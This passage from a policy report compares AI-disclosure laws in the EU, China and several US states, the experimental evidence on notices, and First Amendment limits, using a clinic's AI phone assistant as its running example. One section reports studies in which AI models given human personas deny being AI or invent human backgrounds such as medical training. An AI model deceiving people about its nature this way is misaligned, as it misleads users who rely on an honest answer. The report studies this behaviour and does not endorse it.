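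Marks can also interfere with legitimate uses. Developers train some AI models on artificial data, and if thousands of pictures carry the same watermark, a model may learn the watermark instead of the subject. Schmitt and colleagues suggest keeping two versions of such data, one that a developer can strip of machine-readable marks before training and one with a label for human readers. They read Article 50(2) as requiring both a human-readable label and a machine-readable mark, but its wording requires only that content be marked in a machine-readable format and be detectable.

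A voluntary EU code of practice is meant to make the duty more concrete. Its first draft, from December 2025, combined several techniques because no single one was good enough. Providers would attach digitally signed *metadata* (information stored alongside the content), embed an imperceptible watermark in the content itself, and offer a free tool for checking the marks. If a screenshot removes the metadata, the watermark may survive.

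Under China's labeling measures, in force since September 2025, providers must put an *implicit label* in a file's metadata, and many services must also add an *explicit label* that people can see or hear. In audio, this can be a spoken notice or a rhythm that spells "AI" in Morse code (short, long, short, short). Online platforms must check the metadata of what users post. If the metadata is missing but the platform finds other traces of AI, it must warn the public that the content is suspected to be artificial.

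Only the implicit label is required regardless of how the content appears to people. The rule for explicit labels still depends partly on perception, because the measures refer to China's earlier rules on synthetic media, which list services such as simulated conversation and voice imitation where they may confuse or mislead the public. A user can also ask for content without the explicit label, but the provider must then make clear that the user is responsible for labeling it and must keep a record for at least six months.

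The clinic's callers can't hear a machine-readable mark, so it doesn't help them directly. But if the mark survived transmission over the telephone line, an inspector could run a recording through the vendor's detection tool instead of relying on a listener's judgment.

### How Colorado dropped its ordinary-person tests

Colorado adopted an obviousness exception, then considered a reasonable-person trigger, and ended up with neither. Its 2024 AI act required businesses to tell consumers they were interacting with an AI system unless this would be obvious to a reasonable person. The Colorado Sun (2026) reported in February that the act was due to take effect in June, after two failed attempts to revise it.

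On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed a law repealing and replacing Colorado's 2024 AI Act. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), critics had found the act too complex and burdensome, and xAI had sued to block it. They objected mainly to the duties for "high-risk" AI, such as risk management and impact assessments. The repeal is therefore not evidence that the obviousness exception would have failed, and no Colorado court had applied the exception before the repeal.

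The replacement, SB 26-189, covers software that materially influences important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, loans or health care. It excludes language systems that only provide information or produce content unconnected with a decision, so such a chatbot could pass for human without this law requiring a notice. Health care providers are exempt from most of the law but must give a general notice that they use advanced technologies. A patient who read that notice would know that the clinic uses AI somewhere, but not that an AI had answered their call.

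Colorado's legislature addressed conversational AI in a separate bill. As introduced in February, *House Bill 26-1263* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) would have required a notice to users in general only if "a reasonable person would be misled" into believing that they were interacting with a human. California's SB 243 uses nearly the same words. The Colorado bill would also have required a notice to known minors in every case, as SB 243 does.

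The House had removed that condition by April 20. In the amended text of that date, the Colorado General Assembly required operators to give every user a clear and conspicuous notice:

- at the start of the user's first interaction each day
- at least every three hours in a continuous interaction, or through a notice that stays visible
- whenever the user asks whether the service is artificial.

The Colorado General Assembly's *House Floor Amendment* (2026) added the option of a permanently visible notice, which lets an operator leave a line of text on the screen instead of interrupting the conversation. The amendment also raised the proposed penalty from $1,000 to $5,000 per violation and counted each unlawful output separately.

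Polis signed the bill on May 29, and its duties begin on January 1, 2027. The official summary of the enacted law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), lists a disclosure to users and attaches no reasonable-person condition to it. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263 Fiscal Note* (2026), which also reflects the enacted version, describes a duty to disclose "repetitively and responsively". Both descriptions match the April design.

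Lawmakers added exemptions to the bill while removing the condition. The bill had six exemptions when it was introduced and eleven by April 20, including customer service, shopping and payments, video games, theme parks and entities covered by the state's Health Care Availability Act. In May, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2026) added a twelfth, for certain features inside other software that don't simulate emotional companionship.

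Under that text, the clinic's assistant would probably be exempt on at least two grounds, as customer service and as a tool of a health care provider. Under the introduced version, the clinic could have relied on other exemptions, such as the one for services limited to "a narrow and discrete topic". Colorado dropped the test of whether callers would be misled, but this change does not help the clinic's callers.

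### The argument moves to definitions

The enacted Colorado law covers an AI system that is accessible to the general public and "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction". The word "primarily" could be as hard to interpret as "reasonable", because the same person may use a general-purpose assistant both to debug a spreadsheet and to seek comfort after a breakup. If 80 percent of all messages to an assistant concern work but most users also chat with it about their lives, its coverage under the law depends on whether a court counts messages or users, or looks only at how the company designed and advertised the product.

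NetChoice, an industry association, asked the state to clarify that the phrase excludes general-purpose productivity tools and customer service. The privacy nonprofit FPF (2026) wrote to the state asking for a clearer account of the "narrow and discrete topic" exemption. The exemption can be hard to apply because, for example, a patient who calls about an appointment, which is a narrow topic, will often also talk about their health, which is not.

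Colorado's attorney general filed draft rules in August 2026 and invited comments until October 26. The draft would define "accessible to the general public" as available to consumers directly through a product or service (Colorado Department of Law, 2026). Once a regulator has settled what such a term covers, its meaning doesn't change when AI voices become more natural, which is an advantage over an ordinary-person test.

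Even an unconditional disclosure rule depends partly on how humanlike the AI is if the law defines the systems it covers by their humanlike behavior. Washington's law applies to chatbots that provide "adaptive, human-like responses" and can sustain a relationship or elicit an emotional response. These chatbots must always carry a notice, but a bot that answers in stock phrases could fall outside the definition. Like Maine's test, the law will cover more systems as AI becomes more humanlike.

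A companion app whose character is an obvious cartoon robot could fall outside SB 243's duty to adults but would still have to give notices in Washington if its replies were warm and humanlike. A definition like Washington's depends on how the system behaves, which a reviewer can judge from transcripts without working out what users believed.

Much of the law's practical reach depends on its exemptions for business chatbots. IAPP's *A View from DC*, a column from a privacy professionals' association, predicts that every company will soon use some kind of chatbot to engage consumers, and that these chatbots will become increasingly conversational. Washington excludes bots "only used for a business' operational purposes, productivity, and analysis", as quoted in Fisher Phillips' *Controlling Companion Chatbots*. If the clinic's assistant started phoning elderly patients each week to ask how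 they are, remembering their grandchildren's names and chatting for half an hour, the clinic might call this patient outreach, but it would find it hard to argue that the assistant served only operational purposes.

### When humans and AI share a conversation

Every disclosure rule triggered by the use of AI needs a threshold for how much use counts. A receptionist may read out replies that software suggests. Software may also write replies for an employee to approve, or hand a difficult call to a human and take it back afterwards. The EU guidelines settle only the easier cases, such as the receptionist's.

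Chats in which an employee approves the software's replies are harder to classify. Suppose one worker oversees twelve text chats with patients at once, and the software drafts three replies a minute in each. The worker has to approve 36 replies a minute, which leaves less than two seconds for each. A human would have approved every message, but the patients would hardly be having a conversation with that person.

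Colorado's privacy rules apply to automated decisions rather than conversations, but they contain a distinction that could help. As FPF explains, the rules distinguish between processing with no human involvement, processing that a human merely reviews, and processing in which a human meaningfully considers the data or the output and has the authority to change the outcome. A disclosure law could similarly excuse a notice only if an employee reads each reply, has time to think about it and is free to rewrite it, which would rule out the worker with twelve chats.

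A 2024 California law on patient communications, AB 3030, already makes disclosure depend on human review. It requires health care providers to attach a disclaimer to AI-generated messages about a patient's clinical information, unless a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed them. In an audio message, the disclaimer must come at the start and the end. The requirement doesn't depend on how humanlike the AI is. But the law doesn't cover administrative matters such as appointment scheduling, so it doesn't apply to the clinic's booking calls either.

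With *soundboard* software, a human agent listens to the person on the line and plays recorded clips in reply. The FCC's consumer bureau concluded in 2020 that such calls use a prerecorded voice under American telephone law, even though a human chooses every clip. This classification depends on what the other person hears, regardless of who is in control. Under the same approach, an AI voice reading out a human receptionist's typed words would count as artificial, while a receptionist reading out an AI's words would not.

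Records, like conversations, can mix human and AI work. Schmitt and colleagues describe fact-checking in which AI drafts a verdict and editors rework it over several rounds, until nobody can cleanly separate their contributions from the AI's. They argue that the exception for assistive editing wouldn't apply, because the AI decides whether a claim is true rather than just tidying the prose. A rule based on the use of AI works best when one system produces the whole message, as the clinic's assistant does.

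An opening notice can become false when a call is handed over. If the clinic's assistant announces that it is an AI and then transfers the call to a receptionist, the caller needs to know that a human has taken over. Otherwise the caller may treat the receptionist as software or hang up. An announcement at each change of speaker easily solves this.

### Coverage, certainty, cost and evasion

The table compares the designs for a patient who calls the clinic to book an appointment. The answers are the same for all three versions of the assistant.

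| Design | What the patient hears | Certainty | Main cost | Easiest way around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any AI conversation (Walsh) | A notice at the start | High for pure AI, lower for mixed service | Notices to people who already know | Give a human a nominal role |
| Fixed intervals (New York, Washington, Connecticut) | Nothing, because the assistant is not a companion | High on timing, lower on scope | Interruptions, and age checks where minors get more notices | Present a companion as customer service |
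| Artificial voice (US telephone law) | Nothing, because the patient made the call | High for generated voices, though the FCC's view doesn't bind trial courts | Obtaining and recording consent | Get people to call in |
| Machine-readable marking (EU) | Nothing audible | Low until technical standards settle | Marking and detection tools | Strip the mark |
| Conversational services (Colorado, April 2026 text) | Nothing, because of the exemptions | Depends on "primarily" and the exemptions | Notices, age estimation and annual reports | Fit the product into an exemption |

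This patient would get no notice under any of the enacted designs in the table. That is because of how legislators defined the laws' scope, not because of the triggers. A state could extend New Jersey's rule to telephone calls by changing the rule's definition of where a bot operates.

Unconditional notices are a small burden for a service like the clinic's. If it takes 100 calls a day and the notice lasts four seconds, callers spend less than seven minutes a day in total listening to it. The vendor doesn't need a panel of listeners to assess the voice, or a new assessment when the voice changes. The more serious problem is that people who hear too many redundant notices may start to ignore them.

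An unconditional rule produces fewer unneeded notices as AI becomes more humanlike, unless callers come to expect an AI on every line. With the robotic version, the notice is redundant for 100 out of 100 callers, because they can already hear that they are talking to an AI. With the flawed version, it is redundant for the 40 who recognize the AI, and with the indistinguishable version, for almost nobody. In the United States, unneeded notices also make such a rule more open to free-speech challenges.

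Legislators can remove many redundant notices without going back to an ordinary-person test. They could require any business whose AI converses with the public to disclose this at the start, at each handover and whenever someone asks, and then exempt a few settings:

- products that users open under a name or label that identifies them as AI
- tools for a business's own trained staff
- game characters, where no other human can take part
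- appliances that talk only about their own operation.

An inspector can check each of these from the product and its setting, without playing recordings to listeners. The EU guidelines treat several similar cases as obvious, but only as examples of a test about an average person, so a provider with an unusual product still has to apply that test. Under a fixed list, a provider whose product isn't listed has to give the notice. The clinic would have to give it whichever version it bought, because callers don't open a labeled product and may well expect a receptionist.

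The choice of exemptions matters more than their number. The exemptions on this short list cover situations where people generally know they are using software. Colorado's exemption for customer service is different because customers often expect a human. It may reflect a judgment that mistaking an AI for a human does little harm when the conversation is about a parcel delivery, compared with when the AI is a supposed friend. That reason is defensible for a law aimed at companion chatbots, but it would defeat the purpose of a general disclosure law.

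Machine-readable marking could help prove violations of such a rule. If a patient complains and the clinic insists that a receptionist took the call, a watermark in the recording would be strong evidence that the clinic is wrong. A missing watermark would prove little, since the telephone line may have destroyed it or the vendor may never have added one, so the inspector would then need the vendor's call records.

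## Does telling people that they are dealing with an AI work?

Every law described so far is based on the assumption that a notice helps the people who receive it. Experiments published between 2019 and 2026 only partly support this. Telling people that they are dealing with an AI can make them less willing to answer a call, click on an advertisement or buy something. It does little to make an AI's arguments less persuasive once people are talking to it, and there is little reason to expect it to weaken an emotional attachment. A notice also has to reach people to have any effect, and some AI systems claim to be human when asked.

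### Does the AI admit what it is?

A vendor can guarantee an opening notice by playing a recording before the AI speaks. A truthful answer to a caller who asks whether they are talking to an AI is harder to guarantee, because the model composes it. Utah's on-request rule depends on such answers, and they are also expected under the EU guidelines.

*Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six text models would say they were AI when asked, using 20 versions of the question and 35 sets of instructions. Most of the models said so almost every time when instructed to be a helpful assistant, but less than half of the time when given a simple persona, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane. One model, answering as "Marcus", said he was just a regular guy. A clinic that names its assistant Anna and gives it a receptionist's manner could therefore unintentionally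 make it less likely to say that it is an AI.

*RealityTest* (2026), a larger test from the UK AI Security Institute, used questions that real people had written or spoken in five languages. When asked directly, text models disclosed that they were AI in 8 to 92 percent of cases, depending on the model, and speech models did so in 10 to 57 percent. The researchers then varied the instructions given to the best-performing models.

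| Instructions to the model | How often it disclosed when asked directly |
|---|---|
| None | 75–91% |
| A role, such as customer service agent | 52–78% |
| The role, and an order to stay in character | Lower still |
| The role, and an order never to say it is an AI | 3–27% |

The wording of the question explained more of the variation than the choice of model did. A regulator who calls the clinic and asks one standard question could therefore get a truthful answer that many patients would not get.

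Most people also don't ask directly. The researchers described ambiguous conversations to 784 people and asked what they would say next to find out whether the other party was human. Only 31 percent of the responses were direct questions about this. In others, participants asked personal questions, such as whether the speaker was married, or proposed a video call. About 37 percent of the responses contained no clear test, partly because some participants misunderstood the task.

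Suppose 100 callers wonder whether the clinic's assistant is an AI and behave like these participants. About 31 would ask directly, and between three and about 18 of those would learn that it is, depending on which of the tested speech models the clinic used. Those models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better, but that would help the other 69 callers little because they never ask directly.

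AI models given a human persona can invent a human background when asked indirectly whether they are AI. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) asked 16 models how they had acquired their expertise. Without a human persona, they acknowledged being AI in more than 99 percent of responses. They did so in 60 percent when given the persona of a financial adviser and in 24 percent when given that of a neurosurgeon. Some of the neurosurgeon responses described medical school and years of surgical training.

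In a separate experiment with the neurosurgeon persona, Diep added one sentence to the instructions, "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly", and disclosure rose from 23 to 67 percent. A general order to prioritize honesty raised it only to 26 percent. But Gausen and colleagues found that disclosure stayed below 25 percent despite a similar sentence when the model was also explicitly told to hide that it was an AI. Adding the sentence is therefore an easy way for a careless clinic to improve disclosure, but it does little to stop a dishonest clinic from hiding the AI.

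Gausen and colleagues want developers to train models to disclose that they are AI whenever someone asks, so that businesses building on those models cannot switch disclosure off. Their results show that developers have not yet achieved this. They also concede that this training cannot help people who never think to ask.

### Do people notice and remember the notice?

People rarely miss a prominent notice. In the persuasion experiment described earlier, from *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, some participants saw a card with an AI label before the chat and a banner throughout it. Afterwards, 97.8 percent of them recalled the label. However, 29.5 percent of those who saw no label also reported seeing one, so some of the correct answers were probably guesses based on the chat itself.

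A caption is much less effective. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025), 2,870 British adults saw a news article with either a real photograph or a nearly identical AI image. Only 51.6 percent of those who saw the AI image with a caption disclosing that AI had made it later said it was AI-generated, compared with 45.8 percent of those who saw it without the caption. Participants spent more than 90 seconds on the page on average, so they had time to read the caption.

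The effect of a label also depends on its form and when it appears. ContentGrip's *AI disclosure labels show no downside in ad metrics, MediaScience study finds* reports on a commercial test of video advertisements in which 36 percent of viewers identified an unlabeled advertisement as AI-generated. A text label raised this to 49 percent when it stayed on screen throughout, 46 percent when it appeared in the first three seconds, and 40 percent when it appeared between the fourth and sixth seconds. A small icon was barely better than no label.

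A phone call has no banner, so the clinic's opening sentence has to replace both the card and the banner, and the caller hears it while getting ready to speak. Repeating the sentence is the closest substitute for a banner, but people can learn to ignore notices when there are too many.

That effect, *habituation*, is plausible for AI notices but hard to measure in the experiments described here, which mostly recorded reactions within one session. Gausen and colleagues cite earlier research on attention to warnings. An advertising trade body warns of "label fatigue", according to MediaPost's *IAB AI labeling cuts clickthroughs by a third*, although its members would also like to label less. The risk surely differs between services. A patient who calls the clinic twice a year hears two notices a year, while someone in New York who spends four hours every evening with a companion chatbot would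 get 730, one at the start of each session and another after three hours.

### Does a notice change what people choose?

The best-known evidence that disclosure works comes from a field experiment on sales calls. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to calls from chatbots or human workers. The customers came from a financial services company, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS. Undisclosed bots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Disclosing the bot before the conversation cut purchase rates by more than 79.7 percent.

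The often-quoted figure of about 80 percent is therefore right, but it is a relative reduction in sales. If an undisclosed bot would have sold to 100 customers, a disclosed one would have sold to about 20. Customers who knew about the bot were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was just as competent. The effect was smaller when the bot was disclosed later or when customers had earlier experience with AI. A business can't safely rely on late disclosure, though, because it may come too late under American deception law.

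A newer experiment found a much smaller effect. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) studied automated calls to 11,000 truck drivers on a Chinese freight platform. Telling drivers at the start that the caller was a chatbot made them about 11 percent less likely to respond.

The two experiments measured different things, and a driver offered paid work has more reason to stay on the line than a customer hearing a sales pitch, so comparing them doesn't show that people had grown used to AI. The newer paper's manuscript number also dates from 2022, so its chatbot probably predates today's generative assistants. Neither result transfers directly to the clinic, because its patients make the call themselves and want something from it. They would probably tolerate the AI better than either group did.

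Labels on AI-made content can also put people off:

- NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* reports that wholly AI-made advertisements raised click-through rates by up to 19 percent over those of human experts, but that telling consumers about the AI cut click-through rates by 31.5 percent.
- Niu, Wang and colleagues, in *AI helps until you say it does*, found that fundraising letters raised donations whether AI or people had written them. Once readers learned that AI was involved, the gain disappeared.
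- *AI in disguise*, which covers more than 16 billion displays of online advertisements, found that AI-made images outperformed human ones only if they did not look like AI.

The effect is sometimes positive. *Do Consumers Respond Positively to ChatGPT Aided Ads* reports that disclosing ChatGPT's role made consumers respond better. *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, by Choi, Ghose and colleagues, found mixed effects in an experiment with 152,634 users of an Asian car-sales website. Some users saw a summary of a car's strengths and weaknesses with no label, and others saw it labeled "AI-Generated". The label raised requests for a dealer appointment from 2.5 to 3.0 percent but halved purchases from 0.10 to 0.05 percent, though those purchase rates are based on only 70 and 38 sales. When the summary contained only praise, the label made no visible difference to purchases.

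The researchers' explanation is that readers took both the praise and the criticism more seriously because they believed an AI had processed a great many reviews. They present the lost sales as a drawback of labeling. But a buyer about to spend roughly $62,000 may benefit from thinking twice about real weaknesses. A legislator can't tell from the fall in sales alone whether the notice protected people from a bad purchase or put them off a good one.

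### Does it make people harder to persuade?

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested whether labels make AI-written messages less persuasive, in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans each read an AI-written message in favor of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers attributed the message to an expert AI model, attributed it to a human policy expert, or left it unlabeled. On average, the messages moved support for the policy by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

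That result is stronger than it looks, because many readers learned something new from the label. Of those who saw no label, 39 percent thought a human had written the message and only 31 percent thought an AI had. In the 2026 chatbot experiment, by contrast, at least 98 percent of participants in every group, including those who saw no label, knew they had talked to an AI, so the label could hardly have changed anything. It made almost no difference to how warmly people felt toward the chatbot or how manipulated they felt.

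Neither experiment covers someone who mistakes an AI for a person while talking to it and then learns the truth. The closest evidence is a study by Boissin and colleagues. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* cites it as finding that a conversation persuades people about equally whether they believe they are talking to an AI or a human. One plausible reason is that these systems mostly argue from facts and evidence, and people judge a statistic much the same way whoever supplies it. Disclosure should do more to weaken an appeal that depends on who is speaking, such as "I had the same operation last year".

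A notice cut purchases by 80 percent in one experiment but left persuasion intact in another, partly because the persuasion experiments required people to take part. Participants in the chatbot study had to complete at least two rounds, whereas customers on a sales call could end the conversation early. A notice seems mainly to affect whether people engage and on what terms. Those who stay and listen are persuaded about as much as they would be without one.

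Even a more relevant warning may not be enough. In the shopping experiments in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), some participants learned at the start that the chatbot would promote certain products. More than half of them still chose a sponsored product, although only one in five products was sponsored.

Trust in the source is easier to damage than agreement with an argument. In the news experiment, readers who believed the picture was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter, even when the photograph was real. Adena and colleagues conclude that the belief itself changes behavior. But they asked about the picture after the newsletter choice and could not assign beliefs at random, so readers who already distrusted the article may have been more likely to say its picture was AI-generated. They did assign the label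 at random, and it had no significant effect on demand for the newsletter.

### Attachment and the case against reminders

Users of companion chatbots generally know that they are talking to software, so they learn nothing new from a notice. New York, Washington and other states still require reminders every few hours. In February 2026, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that such reminders are risky.

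UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* argues that reminders are unlikely to reduce the risks much for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot for conversation, and may make things worse for people who are already isolated. The Independent explains the possible harm to isolated people. Someone who confides in a chatbot about a painful problem may become more upset when reminded that their confidant is fundamentally different and separate from them.

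Their article is an opinion piece, not a trial, and the two researchers treat the harm it describes as a hypothesis. They want studies of how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to phrase them, according to Michigan State University (2026), where Campos-Castillo works. A trial could randomly assign users to reminders every hour, every three hours or never, and then compare their distress, loneliness and hours of use.

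Gausen and colleagues review decades of experiments in which people were polite to computers and attributed personalities to them, even when the synthetic voices were crude. Listeners also applied gender stereotypes to male and female computer voices. Speech makes a system seem more like a person than text does, even to users who know it is artificial. These responses are largely automatic, so they may persist after people are told that they are dealing with an AI. A post on the Oxford Uehiro ethics blog similarly doubts that warnings can override such deep tendencies.

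The truck drivers responded more often when the chatbot said "um" and used other fillers, even when it had already disclosed that it was a chatbot. Xu and colleagues suggest that the fillers increased trust and encouraged drivers to share more information. Similarly, the clinic's assistant might phone an elderly patient every week, announce that it is an AI, and then ask about her grandchildren by name. She may miss the calls if they stop, even if she fully understands that the caller is an AI.

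Reminders may also help some users. Knowledge that a chatbot is an AI can fade during a long role-play, and 7 of the 356 reports in *RealityTest* came from users of companion or therapy chatbots who had become unsure what they were talking to. That is a small share, but *RealityTest* did not measure how common this uncertainty is among users of these chatbots. Children may also have a weaker grasp of what a chatbot is. California's reminder for minors tells them both that the chatbot is not human and to take a break, and the break could help even if the disclosure does nothing.

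If Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are right, the timing of reminders matters more than their frequency. Laestadius wants researchers to identify when operators should send reminders and when they should pause them. A statute with a fixed three-hour timer doesn't allow such adjustments. It would interrupt a user describing a bereavement at the same point as one playing a word game. The EU guidelines suggest reminders for companions but set no interval, so the provider has more freedom to choose the moment.

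### What people make of unlabeled material

Labels also affect what viewers can infer from a picture without one. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 pictures on a website are AI-made, and a new law gets 80 percent of those labeled. The website then has 760 unlabeled pictures, of which 60 are AI-made. A viewer who used to put the chance that a picture was AI-made at 30 percent can now reasonably put it at about 8 percent if the picture has no label.

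That inference is correct on average, but it helps people who want to deceive. They are the least likely to label their pictures, so their fakes would be overrepresented among the remaining 60, and viewers would now trust those fakes more. Similarly, if every honest clinic announces its AI on the telephone, a fraudster's unannounced, natural-sounding AI voice becomes more convincing.

People don't seem to automatically take a missing label as a sign that an image is real. In the news experiment, 47.2 percent of readers thought a real photograph with no credit was made by AI, slightly more than the 45.8 percent who thought so of the unlabeled AI image. But each reader saw only one picture, so nobody could learn that the website labeled its AI images. The danger that people will trust unlabeled AI images should grow as labels become common enough for people to rely on them.

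### How much a better trigger can add

These results show a limit to what any change of trigger can achieve. Suppose the clinic uses the indistinguishable version of its assistant and has 1,000 callers. Under the on-request rule, 30 of them would ask and get a disclosure. Under an unconditional rule, all 1,000 would get a notice, and perhaps 900 would take it in. If 6% of callers who know about the AI would rather speak to a human, 54 would ask for one.

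The other 846 callers who took in the notice would learn that the assistant is an AI and book the same appointment. This may still matter to some of them, for instance when they decide how much to say about a symptom. But if the clinic told its assistant to talk patients into an expensive screening test, an AI notice would probably not make the pitch less persuasive to those who stayed on the line. They would also need to know what the assistant was trying to sell them, and none of the triggers compared so far requires the clinic to disclose that.

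## Can a law require disclosure when nobody is misled?

American legislators have a constitutional reason to tie disclosure duties to deception. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, and courts are most willing to allow compelled statements that prevent deception. Maine's law fits that purpose because it requires disclosure only when people might otherwise be deceived. A law that made the clinic announce its AI even when every caller could tell they were hearing an AI would be harder to justify on that ground. A requirement to give a short, factual notice would probably survive a challenge, but no court appears to have ruled on such a case, and the case law is unsettled. European law is less of an obstacle to these requirements.

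### What the state has to show

Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, distinguish three tests for laws that compel speech:

- *Strict scrutiny* is the default when a law dictates what someone says. The law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive.
- *Intermediate scrutiny* applies to commercial speech, such as advertising. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
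- *Zauderer review* applies to factual, uncontroversial disclosures about a business's own goods or services. Most laws survive it.

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they could still owe court costs. The Supreme Court upheld his reprimand for the omission. It reasoned that a seller has little constitutional interest in withholding a fact, because the First Amendment protects commercial speech mainly for its value to consumers. Under its test, a required disclosure must be reasonably related to preventing deception and can't be unjustified or unduly burdensome. The Court thought the risk of deception was self-evident and didn't require a survey to prove it.

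This reasoning fits the clinic's indistinguishable version well but not the robotic one, because without disclosure, only the indistinguishable version leaves callers with a false belief about who answered.

*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) made the lenient *Zauderer* test harder to use. California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion, to tell clients about free or low-cost state services that included abortion. The Supreme Court held that *Zauderer* didn't apply because the notice described the state's services instead of the clinics' own, and because abortion is a controversial topic.

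California also required unlicensed centers to say that they were not licensed medical facilities. Although this was a plain fact about the centers themselves, the Court held that the notice failed even if *Zauderer* applied. The state had shown nothing to suggest that clients didn't already know the centers were unlicensed. The notice was also 29 words long, and the centers had to include it in their advertisements, in as many as 13 languages. This part of the decision is the more serious threat to an unconditional AI notice, because a clinic with a robotic-sounding assistant could argue that its callers already know they are talking to a machine.

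### Is preventing deception the only interest that counts?

Most courts accept reasons for requiring disclosure other than preventing deception. A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld country-of-origin labels on meat in 2014, and the Second Circuit has upheld calorie counts on menus, though neither rule was mainly meant to correct false advertising. The view that preventing deception is the only valid reason is a minority position, according to Sokhansanj and Arnold. Its supporters point out that the Supreme Court has applied *Zauderer* only to misleading advertising.

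Even courts that take the broad view set a limit. In *International Dairy Foods v. Amestoy* (1996), the Second Circuit blocked a Vermont law that required labels on milk from cows treated with a growth hormone. The state had not claimed that the milk was unsafe or different, and the court held that consumer curiosity alone could not justify the labels. If an AI books appointments as well as a receptionist would, a clinic could argue that callers who want to know whether they are talking to an AI are merely curious too.

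The closest recent case concerns a New York law that requires businesses that use customers' data to personalize prices to display "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." The National Retail Federation (2025) argued in its complaint that no facts suggested such pricing deceives or harms consumers. Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the challenge in October 2025. According to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *N.Y. Federal Court Upholds "Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act"* (2025), he held that *Zauderer* is "broad enough to encompass nonmisleading disclosure requirements". He also found that the notice did more than satisfy customers' curiosity, because customers learned from it that others might see a different price.

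The retailers appealed, and the National Retail Federation (2026) argued in its brief that Rakoff had used the wrong test. WLF, a business-friendly legal foundation, filed a supporting brief, and its summary of that brief, *National Retail Federation v. James* (2026), objects that New York failed to show any public harm. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, filed a brief defending the law.

California judge Jesus Bernal was more cautious in March 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI had challenged AB 2013, which requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. Bernal refused to block the law for now, but he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. He thought the case was too far from misleading advertising for *Zauderer* to apply, so he used intermediate scrutiny, as Sokhansanj and Arnold explain. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18 and had published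 no decision ten days later, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). Its decision could make AI notice laws easier or harder to defend across the western states.

### Testing "this is an AI" against the doctrine

Suppose a state requires every business whose AI talks with customers to begin those conversations with "You are speaking with an AI assistant." A court would have to accept several premises before it could apply the lenient test and uphold the law.

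*The notice is commercial speech.* The clinic sells medical services, and the call arranges one of them. The state would be compelling the clinic to speak, and the clinic has free-speech rights whether or not its software does. It therefore matters little here whether an AI's own output is protected speech, a question on which legal scholars disagree. Salib, for example, argues that it isn't, though it gets some indirect protection.

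*The notice is purely factual.* If the duty applies only when an AI is talking, the notice is true whenever the law requires it. Rakoff reasoned the same way about the pricing notice. Fixed wording could still become false if a human takes over. The Ninth Circuit has rejected a warning that a weedkiller ingredient was "known" to cause cancer, because consumers would misunderstand the word. "AI assistant" has no similar technical meaning that an ordinary caller would misunderstand.

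*The notice is uncontroversial.* The clinic and its critics may disagree about AI, but they can agree that an AI answered the telephone. By contrast, *The Right Not to Speak* (Calvert, 2026) argues that new state laws requiring social media warnings are probably unconstitutional because they force platforms to deliver the government's subjective opinion about the dangers of their products. A notice that an AI "may manipulate you" would invite the same objection.

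*The notice addresses a real problem.* This premise is the weakest one for the robotic version, but the state can defend the rule for AI assistants as a group. In *Milavetz, Gallop & Milavetz v. United States* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a rule that bankruptcy lawyers describe themselves in advertisements as debt relief agencies. Congress had evidence of a pattern of misleading advertisements and didn't have to show that this firm's advertisements were misleading.

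Suppose a state requires an AI notice on 500 telephone lines, and 50 of them sound so robotic that the notice is redundant. The requirement still looks like a reasonable fit under *Zauderer*. Under intermediate scrutiny, the operators of those 50 lines could argue for an exemption. The state could answer that it would have to run listening tests to decide who qualified, and that callers would go without a notice whenever a provider wrongly decided that its line sounded robotic enough.

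That argument gets stronger as AI becomes more humanlike, because the unconditional rule is then justified by almost the same interest as Maine's test. This would not hold if callers came to expect an AI on every line.

*The notice is not unduly burdensome.* It takes about four seconds. Disclosure drove customers away in the sales-call experiment, and a business might cite that as a burden. That evidence also helps the state, because customers who leave when they learn a fact are not merely curious about it.

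### Anonymous speakers, satire and news

Disclosure requirements face much stricter legal limits outside commerce. Lamo and Calo (2019), in *Regulating Bot Speech*, begin with Duplex, a Google system that called restaurants and hairdressers and spoke with convincing "ums" and pauses. They accept that requiring a bot to identify itself looks harmless at first, but they object to laws that cover every bot.

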